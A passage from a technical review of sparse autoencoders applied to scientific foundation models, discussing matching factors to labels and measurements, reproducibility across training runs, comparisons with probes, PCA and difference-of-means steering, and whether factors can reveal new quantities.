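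Part of the advantage may also come from Boltz-2 itself, because the baseline neurons come from a different model. Boltz-2's own neurons would be a fairer baseline, and an untrained Boltz-2 would show which factors depend on training. Migliorini and colleagues report neither comparison.

### Predicting the model's own predictions

Boltz-2 also predicts *affinity*, a measurable physical quantity that describes how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. Migliorini and colleagues tested whether the factors predict affinity by fitting a linear model to each factor's highest activation in a complex, with a penalty that removes most factors. On a separate benchmark, 291 of the 16,384 factors at layer 64 predicted affinity with an $R^2$ of 0.53, down from 0.82 on the training complexes. At layer 33, the benchmark $R^2$ was 0.37.

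However, the target was the affinity predicted by Boltz-2, not a laboratory measurement. The result shows that some factors are related to the model's output, which is unsurprising in a late layer. The researchers also ran Boltz-2 without its usual input of related protein sequences, which changed the predicted affinities substantially. Size could contribute as well, because the highest activation tends to increase with the number of tokens. A baseline using only the number of tokens would test for that.

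Factor 3888 may mark failed predictions. It is active on complexes with lower predicted affinity, and in the examples shown, the small molecule has separated from the protein. Measuring the distance between the molecule and the protein in the predicted structures would test this idea without annotation.

### Why a label is weaker evidence than a measurement

A measured quantity has a value for every input, so a factor can match it closely or loosely. If a factor follows exposure to water, a half-exposed amino acid should activate it more than a buried one and less than a fully exposed one. To match a yes-or-no label, a factor only has to be active where the label applies and inactive elsewhere, so very different factors can match the same label. For example, "transmembrane" could fit a factor for hydrophobicity or one for a large family of membrane proteins.

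Protein labels often depend on sequence. Curators may give a protein a label because its sequence resembles that of another protein studied in the laboratory. ESM-2 also learned from sequences, so a factor may match such a label only because both reflect sequence similarity. Mismatches are hard to interpret too, because databases are incomplete. A factor that correctly marks an unrecorded binding site is counted as a false positive.

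Quantities from DFT are better references than labels, since they have a value for every crystal and come from a fixed calculation, but they contain that calculation's errors. The band gaps that Stepurko and Laulainen used come from a method that underestimates measured gaps by roughly 30–50%. The same percentage shortfall for every crystal wouldn't affect a factor's correlation with the gaps. Because the shortfall varies between crystals, a factor could correlate more strongly with the calculated gaps than with the measured ones.

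### DNA and single cells

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compares its SAE factors with 55 kinds of annotation on the human genome. The factors scored higher than the raw embeddings on 42 of them, and 26 annotations had an F1 above 0.7. For rare annotations, some of this advantage could come from sparse factors producing fewer false alarms, as with rare functional groups in SMI-TED.

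For Borzoi, which predicts gene activity from DNA, the references are closer to physics. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* matches factors from its early layers to *motifs*, the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind. The usual score for a motif adds up one term per position,

$$S = \sum_i \log \frac{p_i(b_i)}{q(b_i)} ,$$

where $b_i$ is the DNA letter at position $i$, $p_i$ is how often each letter occurs there in known binding sites, and $q$ is how often it occurs in general. A filter in a network's first convolutional layer computes a sum of the same form. Unlike molecular weight, though, a motif needs particular weights, and a random filter would usually respond to a meaningless pattern. A close match to a known motif is therefore fairly good evidence of learning. Other factors respond to transposable elements, sequences that recur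 throughout the genome, and an SAE might find those even in an untrained network because they are so common in the input.

Single-cell models take the activity of thousands of genes as input. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports that about 64% of SAE factors from the model AIDO.Cell have a statistically significant Gene Ontology annotation, compared with about 34% of the raw activations. A factor has such an annotation when more of its linked genes share a Gene Ontology term than chance would predict. For example, if a term covers 200 of 20,000 genes, a random set of 100 genes should contain about one with that term, so finding eight would be highly significant.

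But genes with related functions tend to be active in the same cells, so any factor that groups genes whose activity rises and falls together can pass the test, whether the grouping comes from the model or directly from the data. The 34% for raw activations shows that passing isn't very hard. Running the same test on principal components of the gene activity, without a model, would give a better idea of what the SAE and AIDO.Cell contribute.

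Factors can also follow how an experiment was done. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* describes biological and technical signals in the factors of the models scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. Editing the factors reduced unwanted technical effects while preserving the main biological signal. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2025) tested SAEs without annotations by using simulated data, for which the generating variables are known.

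Intervening on a factor tests its effect more directly than labeling it does, and the results don't always match the label. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* reports that a high correlation between a factor and a concept did not guarantee that steering the factor would control the model's output. An alternative design, the Ordered SAE, identified steerable factors more reliably, but those factors' activation patterns were harder to interpret.

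EpiBERT predicts which stretches of DNA are accessible in a given type of cell, a property laboratories measure directly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* reports 57 factors in an early layer and 215 in a late one that distinguish cells grown in the laboratory from cells taken from tissue. Steering closed 11.2% of the gap between the model's predictions for the two contexts, about 4.5 times as much as a random control. The random control makes this stronger evidence than the hurricane edits in GraphCast, although most of the gap remained. Researchers may also have prepared the laboratory-grown and tissue samples differently, so some of these factors could be following the preparation instead of the biology.

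## Do the same factors appear when the autoencoder is trained again?

Researchers found most of the factors described so far in a single trained SAE. Training starts from random weights, and many dictionaries can rebuild the same embeddings about equally well, so a second run on the same network may produce different factors. A polarity factor that appears under only one seed may still follow polarity well, but it is probably one of many ways to divide up the embedding rather than a unit of the network itself.

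### Comparing two dictionaries

The order of an SAE's factors is arbitrary, so factor 11 in one run has no connection with factor 11 in the next. Before comparing two runs, a researcher has to pair up their factors, usually by direction. One method matches each factor in one run to the factor in the other whose direction has the highest cosine similarity, but this can give two factors the same partner. A stricter method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In practice the choice matters little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tried both methods on SAEs for GPT-2, and the resulting sets of matched factors overlapped by 98%.

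Many studies count two factors as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This rule is generous because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, at which half of one direction's squared length comes from the component perpendicular to the other.

Researchers can also run the same inputs through both SAEs and correlate the factors' activations. The result can differ from a comparison of directions because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, the directions can look fairly stable while the activations are not. On the image model CLIP, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) paired factors once by direction and once by their average activation on each of 50,000 images. The training methods ranked in the same order of consistency under both pairings. This supports comparisons between methods, but it doesn't show that each factor had the same partner in both pairings.

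Neither comparison guarantees that two matched factors have the same effect on the network's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends removing each one and comparing the effects. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### SynFlowNet: most directions do not return

A S and colleagues trained their 1,024-factor SAE with five seeds and compared the directions. The average best-match cosine was 0.237, while dictionaries of random directions gave 0.214.

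The chance value is this high because each factor has 1,024 potential partners. The squared entries of a unit vector in $d$ dimensions add up to 1, so each is $1/d$ on average. The cosine between two random directions therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{256}} = 0.0625 .$$

Among 1,024 draws from a bell curve, the largest absolute value is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, which here is $3.4 \times 0.0625 \approx 0.21$. Counting only positive cosines would give a figure nearer 0.20, so A S and colleagues probably ignored the sign. If so, their comparison would treat opposite directions as a match, even though a factor for heavy molecules differs from one for light molecules.

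The small excess over chance is weak evidence that the same factors reappear, because the chance level assumes random directions spread evenly over all 256 dimensions. An SAE's directions follow the embeddings, which may vary mostly within fewer dimensions. Two unrelated dictionaries confined to the same 210 dimensions would already have an average best match of about 0.236.

A few factors match far better than chance allows. In an average comparison, 2.71% of the 1,024 factors (about 28) have a cosine above 0.5, and 0.97% (about 10) have one above 0.7. A cosine of 0.5 is eight standard deviations from zero, so random directions would almost never produce one, even among the roughly one million pairs. A S and colleagues restrict their claims about single factors to this reproducible group.

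They don't report whether the halogen and boron factors belong to it. Size factor 11 isn't covered, because it comes from the undercomplete SAE, whose factors have no fixed direction. Comparing which molecules activate the factors across training runs would settle both questions. If each of the five SAEs has a factor that is active almost only on molecules with bromine, the bromine factor is reproducible for a chemist's purposes, even if the directions differ.

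Patil and colleagues found similarly low agreement in SAEs trained on small equation-solving networks. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine was between 0.33 and 0.37, and 1–2% of factors exceeded 0.7. The cosine expected by chance is higher here, somewhat under 0.3, because the embeddings have only 128 dimensions. Yet the best correlation with $x - 30t$, which is little more than the input $t$, was nearly the same in three separately trained networks, with a mean of 0.943 and a standard deviation of 0.008. A match can therefore be reproducible without reflecting anything the network learned.

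### PolarBERT: some roles return

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four SAEs on PolarBERT's event summary. To compare them by role, they repeated the whole search in each SAE and checked whether some factor passed the same tests. The table gives each factor's AUROC on held-out events and whether the result still held after matching on other variables such as brightness.

| Role | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
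|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean events | 0.91, yes | 0.87, no | 0.91, yes | 0.996, yes |
| Clean events, second factor | 0.69, yes | 0.74, no | 0.69, yes | 0.68, yes |
| Auxiliary-dominated events | 0.84, yes | 0.75, no | none found | 0.75, no |

A bright-clean factor appears in all four runs and passes full validation in three. It also appears, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.99, in every SAE trained with a different dictionary size or sparsity. The auxiliary factor passes full validation only in run 1. The study's main results come from that run, so without the other three, the auxiliary factor would have looked about as well established as the bright-clean one.

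The interventions followed the same pattern. Removing the bright-clean factor had no notable effect on the predicted direction in any run but raised the predicted error in all four. Removing the auxiliary factor lowered the predicted error in the three runs where it appeared, but the decrease exceeded the minimum effect size only in run 1.

The large clean and auxiliary families were more reproducible than the auxiliary factor, and each had more than 100 members in every run. Removing the whole auxiliary family lowered the predicted error by a similar amount each time. But the families are not interchangeable. In one run, removing the clean family changed the direction head's output by about 10 degrees, because the family happened to include a factor needed to rebuild the summary.

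Factor 973, which had failed as a brightness factor, also had a counterpart in all four runs, although in one run the counterpart was split between two factors. Evidently, a factor can recur because it is necessary for the SAE's reconstruction, even if it matches no physical property.

### Why the two results are compatible

SynFlowNet's SAEs might look more reproducible if researchers compared them by role, and PolarBERT's might look less so if they compared directions. Matching by role is much easier to satisfy. Suppose a factor in one run and a factor in another each have a correlation $r$ with molecular weight. Their correlation with each other need only be at least

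$$2r^2 - 1 .$$

Two factors that each correlate with size at $r = 0.76$, the value for SynFlowNet's size factor, could correlate with each other at as little as 0.16. Both could be called a "size factor" and have little else in common. Even the bright-clean factors may differ, because the one in run 4 separates its events much more sharply than the others. Correlating their activations on the same events would show how similar they are.

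Gerasimov and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why SAEs can learn different directions in different runs while capturing the same information. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the initial weights. The unstable factors, which reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, lay mostly in a part of the embedding space that had fewer effective dimensions and was much the same in every run. The SAEs seem to learn different axes within this shared region.

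They reproduced this instability with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 of the true directions were unrestricted and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but a factor for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that crowding into a plane is enough to cause instability, though instability in real SAEs may have other causes too. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also links a factor's stability to how crowded its surroundings are.

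If the same holds for scientific models, the factors for the continuous quantities that physicists care about most may be the least reproducible. Halogens are separate categories, so each could have its own direction. The cleanliness and brightness of PolarBERT's events vary continuously and together, so an SAE can divide their range in many ways.

### How common instability is

SAEs trained on language models also show low agreement between runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of TopK SAEs trained on the same language-model data in the same order. It counts a factor as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both match it to the same factor in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of 32,768 factors were shared, and in Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 were.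 Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's factors appeared in no other run.

Many of the unshared factors were easy to interpret, so a clear label does not guarantee that a factor will reappear when the autoencoder is trained again. One such factor responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was only 0.10, and the partner responded to something else.

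Other studies report better agreement. With GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the average factor reappeared in about 75% of runs. Their dictionary was half the size of the Pythia one, and they required only the decoder directions to match. *Position* reports an average matched cosine of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model and argues that every SAE study should publish such a figure.

The studies also disagree about which kind of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, while *Position* found the reverse. Gerasimov and colleagues also found L1 more stable, counting a factor as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs. At about 60 active factors, 81% of factors were stable with L1 and 52% with TopK, but the L1 version explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for TopK).

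In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, overlap fell when more factors were active at a time and rose with longer training. SynFlowNet's SAE was at a disadvantage on both because it keeps many factors active for such a short embedding and was trained on the same small dataset 50 times, while the Pythia SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens. More data might help, but it probably wouldn't make every factor stable, since the share of unstable factors in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that with small datasets, encoder and decoder weights can agree on how to pair the factors even if few pairs point in nearly the same direction.

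Instability matters less if the factors that vary are unimportant, and in GPT-2 they largely were. Removing stable factors damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But the unstable factors were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and in science a rare factor may be the interesting one. SynFlowNet's boron factor is one such rare factor, and it looks especially likely to be lost when the autoencoder is trained again.

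Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting factors were stable across training runs, although many still had convincing automatic explanations. Retraining SAEs could therefore complement the untrained-network control in scientific models. If SAEs on an untrained SynFlowNet also produced halogen factors, researchers could check whether those factors recur as reliably as the ones from the trained network.

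### Attempts to make factors reproducible

The best-known remedy limits where directions can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, grouped the embeddings of an image model into 32,000 clusters and required each direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. A relaxed version allows a small departure $\Lambda$:

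$$D = WC + \Lambda ,$$

where the rows of $C$ are the cluster centres, $W$ holds the weights, and the rows of $D$ are the directions. On DINOv2, the average matched cosine between runs rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, and the explained variance hardly changed.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the improvement comes from the starting point. The archetypal SAEs in different runs all began with the same cluster centres as their directions, so their dictionaries were identical before training. When they gave each run a random start on Pythia 160M, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between archetypal dictionaries was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK. On DINOv2, ordinary TopK SAEs that started from shared cluster centres ended up at a distance of 0.07 from each other, compared with 0.24 for the archetypal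 SAEs.

They also identify a measurement problem. If embeddings lie far from the origin, all the cluster centres point in roughly the same direction, so any two look similar. Subtracting the average embedding first reduced the mean cosine between centres from 0.30 to about zero on DINOv2. (A S and colleagues standardised their embeddings, so this problem shouldn't affect the SynFlowNet figures.) The tests used only one language model and images of rabbits, with untuned settings, so archetypal SAEs might still help elsewhere. But the original comparison doesn't show that they do, because runs that start from the same dictionary can agree because of that shared start rather than because of the data.

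Brzozowski and Chung's *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes tying each factor's encoder weights to its decoder direction, which removes some of the freedom that lets separate runs learn different factors. *Beyond SAEs* replaces the SAE with a form of sparse coding, which was the most consistent of the methods the paper compared on CLIP.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead use the variation between runs. They pool the factors of several SAEs, remove near-duplicates, and build a new dictionary from those that reappear most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable factors. Selecting factors by how often they reappear could discard rare but real ones, so a scientific study should check what is lost. Trying the method on SynFlowNet's surviving embeddings would at least take little computing power, since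 A S and colleagues trained their SAEs on a single modest graphics card.

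## What do sparse autoencoders add to simpler methods?

Researchers can retrain an SAE to see which factors return, but simpler methods mostly avoid this extra work. Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the same directions on every run, and a linear probe uses labels to find the property of interest directly. When researchers already know which property they want, the evidence mostly favours the simpler methods. The case for SAEs is stronger when researchers don't know what to look for.

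### Predicting a known property

The largest comparison with probes comes from language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained probes to solve them from Gemma-2-9B's internal embeddings. For the SAE probes, they fitted a logistic regression to the factors, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the embeddings.

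With so many tasks, an SAE probe will win some by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a researcher who tries every method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then measures it on test data. This researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having the option slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes didn't help when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. They did worse than plain logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language. A post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes early gains for SAEs that disappeared whenever the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

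At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar result on one task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Their test data disguised some harmful requests in ways that were absent from the training data. A linear probe on the embedding was nearly perfect even on these. It took about 20 SAE factors together to fit the training data, and they also worked on similar prompts but did clearly worse on the new disguises. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction did worse there too, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority in 2025.

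An SAE computes its code from the embedding, so it can lose information but can't add any. SynFlowNet's SAE similarly lost information about flexibility.

Noisy labels don't seem to explain the gap between SAEs and probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial embeddings whose true features are known exactly, and labelled probes still did better, with an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Better SAEs have not closed the gap on real text. A newer design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat older SAEs on a standard benchmark but was only marginally better on the 113 tasks.

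The argument for probes is even stronger in chemistry, where software can often calculate the labels. It can compute the molecular weight and logP of a million molecules, so there is little reason to use an SAE to predict either. But probes find only what the researcher looks for. Smith and colleagues noticed from their SAE that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. A probe could have used these differences to tell the prompts apart. They think they could have found this without an SAE, given more time.

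### Summarising an embedding without labels

PCA, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and SAEs all rebuild an embedding as a weighted sum of directions. PCA requires perpendicular directions and allows weights of either sign. NMF requires every weight and every entry of every direction to be non-negative. An SAE allows any directions but only a few positive weights at a time. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that PCA's weights are a linear function of the embedding, while NMF and SAEs compute theirs nonlinearly, which may help them extract concepts.

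Suppose a network stores two concepts along directions 60 degrees apart, and each input contains one of them with a strength $s$ that varies. The embeddings then lie on two rays. If both concepts are equally common and vary equally in strength, PCA places one axis midway between the rays and the other perpendicular to it. The coordinates of an input are

$$(0.87\,s,\; +0.5\,s) \quad\text{or}\quad (0.87\,s,\; -0.5\,s),$$

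depending on which concept it contains. One component measures the amount of either concept, and the other measures the difference between them. An SAE can give each concept its own factor and describe each input with a single number.

The better description depends on the question. If the two concepts are chlorine and bromine, the SAE's factors match the individual elements, while one PCA component matches the total amount of halogen. PCA can therefore do better on quantities that many concepts contribute to, such as total charge in PolarBERT.

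Benson and colleagues compared these methods on satellite embeddings, allowing each the same number of active components. The SAEs reconstructed the embeddings better than PCA, NMF and independent component analysis. However, the comparison favours SAEs if the aim is compression. With 16 active components, PCA uses the same 16 directions for every patch of land, while the SAE chooses 16 out of 1,024 each time. Recording that choice takes

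$$\log_2 \binom{1024}{16} \approx 116 \text{ bits},$$

as much as seven extra numbers stored at 16 bits each. PCA should then get about 23 components instead of 16. For a person reading the code, though, the number of active factors matters more than the number of bits.

The factors also varied over shorter distances than the raw embedding. In two of the SAE types, 23% to 32% of the factors' variance lay within patches 640 metres across, compared with 9% for the embedding. Factors from an SAE with random, frozen directions also varied over short distances, so sparsity is again the likely cause. A factor that switches on and off probably creates sharp edges even where the landscape changes gradually.

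The post *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* reports that 99.8% of the factors from SAEs on two gene-activity models, Geneformer and scGPT, are invisible to methods such as singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. If "invisible" means that no single axis matches the factor, most of this result is unavoidable. Geneformer has 18 layers of 1,152 dimensions, or 20,736 axes in total, so at most about a quarter of its 82,525 factors could have their own axis. Together, the axes still span the whole embedding, so a linear probe could detect any of these factors' directions.

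### Steering by subtracting averages

If researchers have examples with and without a concept, they can find a steering direction by subtracting the average embeddings:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}} .$$

They then add a multiple of $w$ to the embedding while the model runs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this *difference of means* with SAEs and other methods on two Gemma language models, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. It measured how well each method detects a concept, and how well it makes the model write about the concept while staying fluent and following instructions. The second measure, the steering score, runs from 0 to 2.

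| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE factor, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE factor, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Choosing the SAE factor with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. Much of the SAE's poor detection therefore came from inaccurate factor names. The linear probe was also excellent at detection but poor at steering. A probe may detect a concept by subtracting anything that could be confused with it, so adding the probe's direction to an embedding may not produce the concept.

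Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that SAEs did badly because of how researchers chose and labelled the factors. They matched factors to users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these factors worked almost as well as LoRA but still less well than prompting. This test is easier because it leaves out concepts for which the SAE has no good factor. The tags also seem to be simpler concepts, since prompting improved too. Still, the factors mostly produced the topics their tags named, which is good evidence that a factor chosen by correlation can affect the output.

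Weather and fluid models usually take no written instructions, so they can't be prompted, and the main alternative to SAEs is difference of means. Researchers have used difference of means to control the fluid model Walrus without training an SAE, and it beat most of the SAEs in the AION-1 test.

Its weakness is that $w$ contains everything that differs between the two sets of examples. If each embedding is a sum of directions $d_j$ with strengths $z_j$, then

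$$w = \sum_j \left(\bar{z}_{j,\text{with}} - \bar{z}_{j,\text{without}}\right) d_j .$$

Suppose flows with strong vortices have an average vortex strength of 3 and an average speed of 2, while the other flows average 1 and 1.5. Then $w$, the difference between these averages, is 2 in vortex strength and 0.5 in speed, so adding it makes the fluid faster as well as more turbulent. Comparing only flows with the same speed would remove the speed term. An SAE with separate factors for vortices and speed could also remove it, without new simulations, and could reveal other differences between the two groups that nobody had thought to match.

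### Networks that are sparse by design

In *Gini in a Bottleneck*, the sparse molecular network from 2020, each predicted property is a weighted sum of units pooled over the atoms. The training procedure measures how unequal the $n$ weights $w_i$ are with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

$$g = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \big||w_i| - |w_j|\big|}{2n^2\,\overline{|w|}} .$$

The Gini coefficient $g$ is 0 when all weights have the same size and close to 1 when a single weight dominates. Training divides the prediction loss by $g^{m}$. With $m = 10$, the value used for small molecules, raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the loss 357-fold, so training strongly favours a few dominant weights. *Gini in a Bottleneck* reports that after this training only about a dozen units mattered for the energy of a molecule's highest occupied electron orbital, and that the prediction error did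 not increase.

Errors rose by 24% to 31% for other properties, namely polarisability, heat capacity and total energy, which all grow with the size of the molecule. The sparse network also lacked one of the ordinary network's layers, so the sparsity penalty may not be the only cause.

In a follow-up, *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021) added a penalty that pushes the patterns different units form over a molecule's atoms to be perpendicular, so that two units don't highlight the same atoms. They asked 15 medicinal chemists which of several coloured maps best explained a property such as low solubility. The chemists chose maps from the penalised network more often than chance, while maps from the ordinary network did no better than random ones.

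That is evidence that the maps agree with chemists' intuition, which could be wrong about a particular molecule. The penalties also lowered $R^2$ on all ten laboratory properties, by 0.01 to 0.13, with the largest losses on the two properties with the fewest measurements. Henderson and colleagues did no tuning, so some of this loss may be avoidable. SAEs leave the original network unchanged, so they avoid this loss, and they can be applied to a model such as GraphCast that would be very expensive to retrain.

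### Cell types in a pathology model

Pathology models, which process microscope images of stained tissue, offer a useful test because researchers can count the cells in each image. In *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on one of these models. One factor had a correlation of 0.7 with the number of plasma cells, a type of immune cell, and so accounts for about half of the variance in the count. The best entry of the raw embedding had a correlation of 0.29, which accounts for less than a tenth.

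A linear probe trained on labels would be a stronger baseline than a single entry because it can combine all the entries. The comparison with a single entry shows that the SAE gathers information about plasma cells in one place, but not that it is a better way to count them.

The study's control is more convincing. A later version, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, reports that a model trained on everyday photographs had no comparable factors for cell types. Both models were trained on real images, so the factors seem to depend on training with tissue images. In SynFlowNet, by contrast, even a network with random weights encoded the properties of interest. The later version also reports that the factors work on a second dataset and that deeper layers of the model depend less on which scanner produced the image. However, it notes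 that the factors still do not fully isolate single concepts.

Scanners can still affect how factors activate. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) applied 69 named factors for grading prostate cancer to images from several sources without retraining the SAE. On tumour tissue, these factors accounted for a median of 38% to 45% of the code's total activation in most cases, but only 31% on images from one make of scanner.

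Whether a factor has a clear meaning also depends on who judges it. For *Histoscope*, pathologists looked at images that activate each factor, without knowing how the software had classified it, and judged 82% of the factors to be single-concept. These included all 50 factors that the software had classified as single-concept and many that it had not. A stricter check compares factors with a separate measurement of the same tissue. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) scores factors against cell types identified from gene activity, and penalises factors that respond to several types.

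### Finding what nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the disappointing results above come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. They say SAEs do better when the task is to discover concepts than in probing and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept. In one of their examples, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selected the factors that predicted clicks, and had a language model name them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than asking a language model directly or using older methods of text analysis.

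An unreliable factor does less harm in this kind of work. Once the researchers hypothesize that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can test this without the SAE by labeling the headlines by topic. The test would still be valid even if the factor had missed half of the protest headlines.

But Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a weak sense. A familiar concept such as surprise counts as a discovery if the researcher didn't know beforehand that it would predict clicks. By that standard, researchers have already used SAEs to make discoveries in scientific models. MolFormer has factors for the position of a carbon atom in a line of text, and GraphCast has factors for the uneven links in its mesh. Few people would have thought to train probes for either. These discoveries are about the models rather than about molecules or weather, but they are useful for finding the models' flaws.

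A factor would have to meet a higher standard to count as a new physical quantity. Researchers would need to define the quantity by a formula or a measurement that doesn't involve the network, show that it predicts something existing quantities do not, and have others confirm this on new data. The matches in SynFlowNet, GraphCast and PolarBERT don't meet this standard. The researchers compared factors with lists of quantities that already had names, so they couldn't have found a new one this way. Any new quantities in these models would be among the factors that matched nothing, which in PolarBERT were the majority.

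Naming those factors is the hard part. A language model can read the headlines that activate a factor and suggest a topic, but Benson and colleagues point out that no comparable method exists for satellite pixels. They compared three hand-picked factors with maps of climate and natural vegetation to look for subtypes within broad classes of land cover, such as kinds of woodland, but the results were not reliable enough for practical use. For a simulator, one could instead fit a short formula that predicts a factor's activation from the local velocity, pressure and their gradients, then test it on flows the network has never processed. An unmatched factor may also be an accident of one training run, so it would make sense to start with factors that appear in several runs.

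Proteins may be an easier case, because laboratories can test a prediction before anyone has a formula. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which factors from a protein model predicted how well proteins withstand heat. Those factors suggest hypotheses about which parts of the sequence are responsible. Laboratories could test the hypotheses by changing those parts in new proteins and measuring the temperature at which the proteins unfold, and the result wouldn't depend on the SAE.
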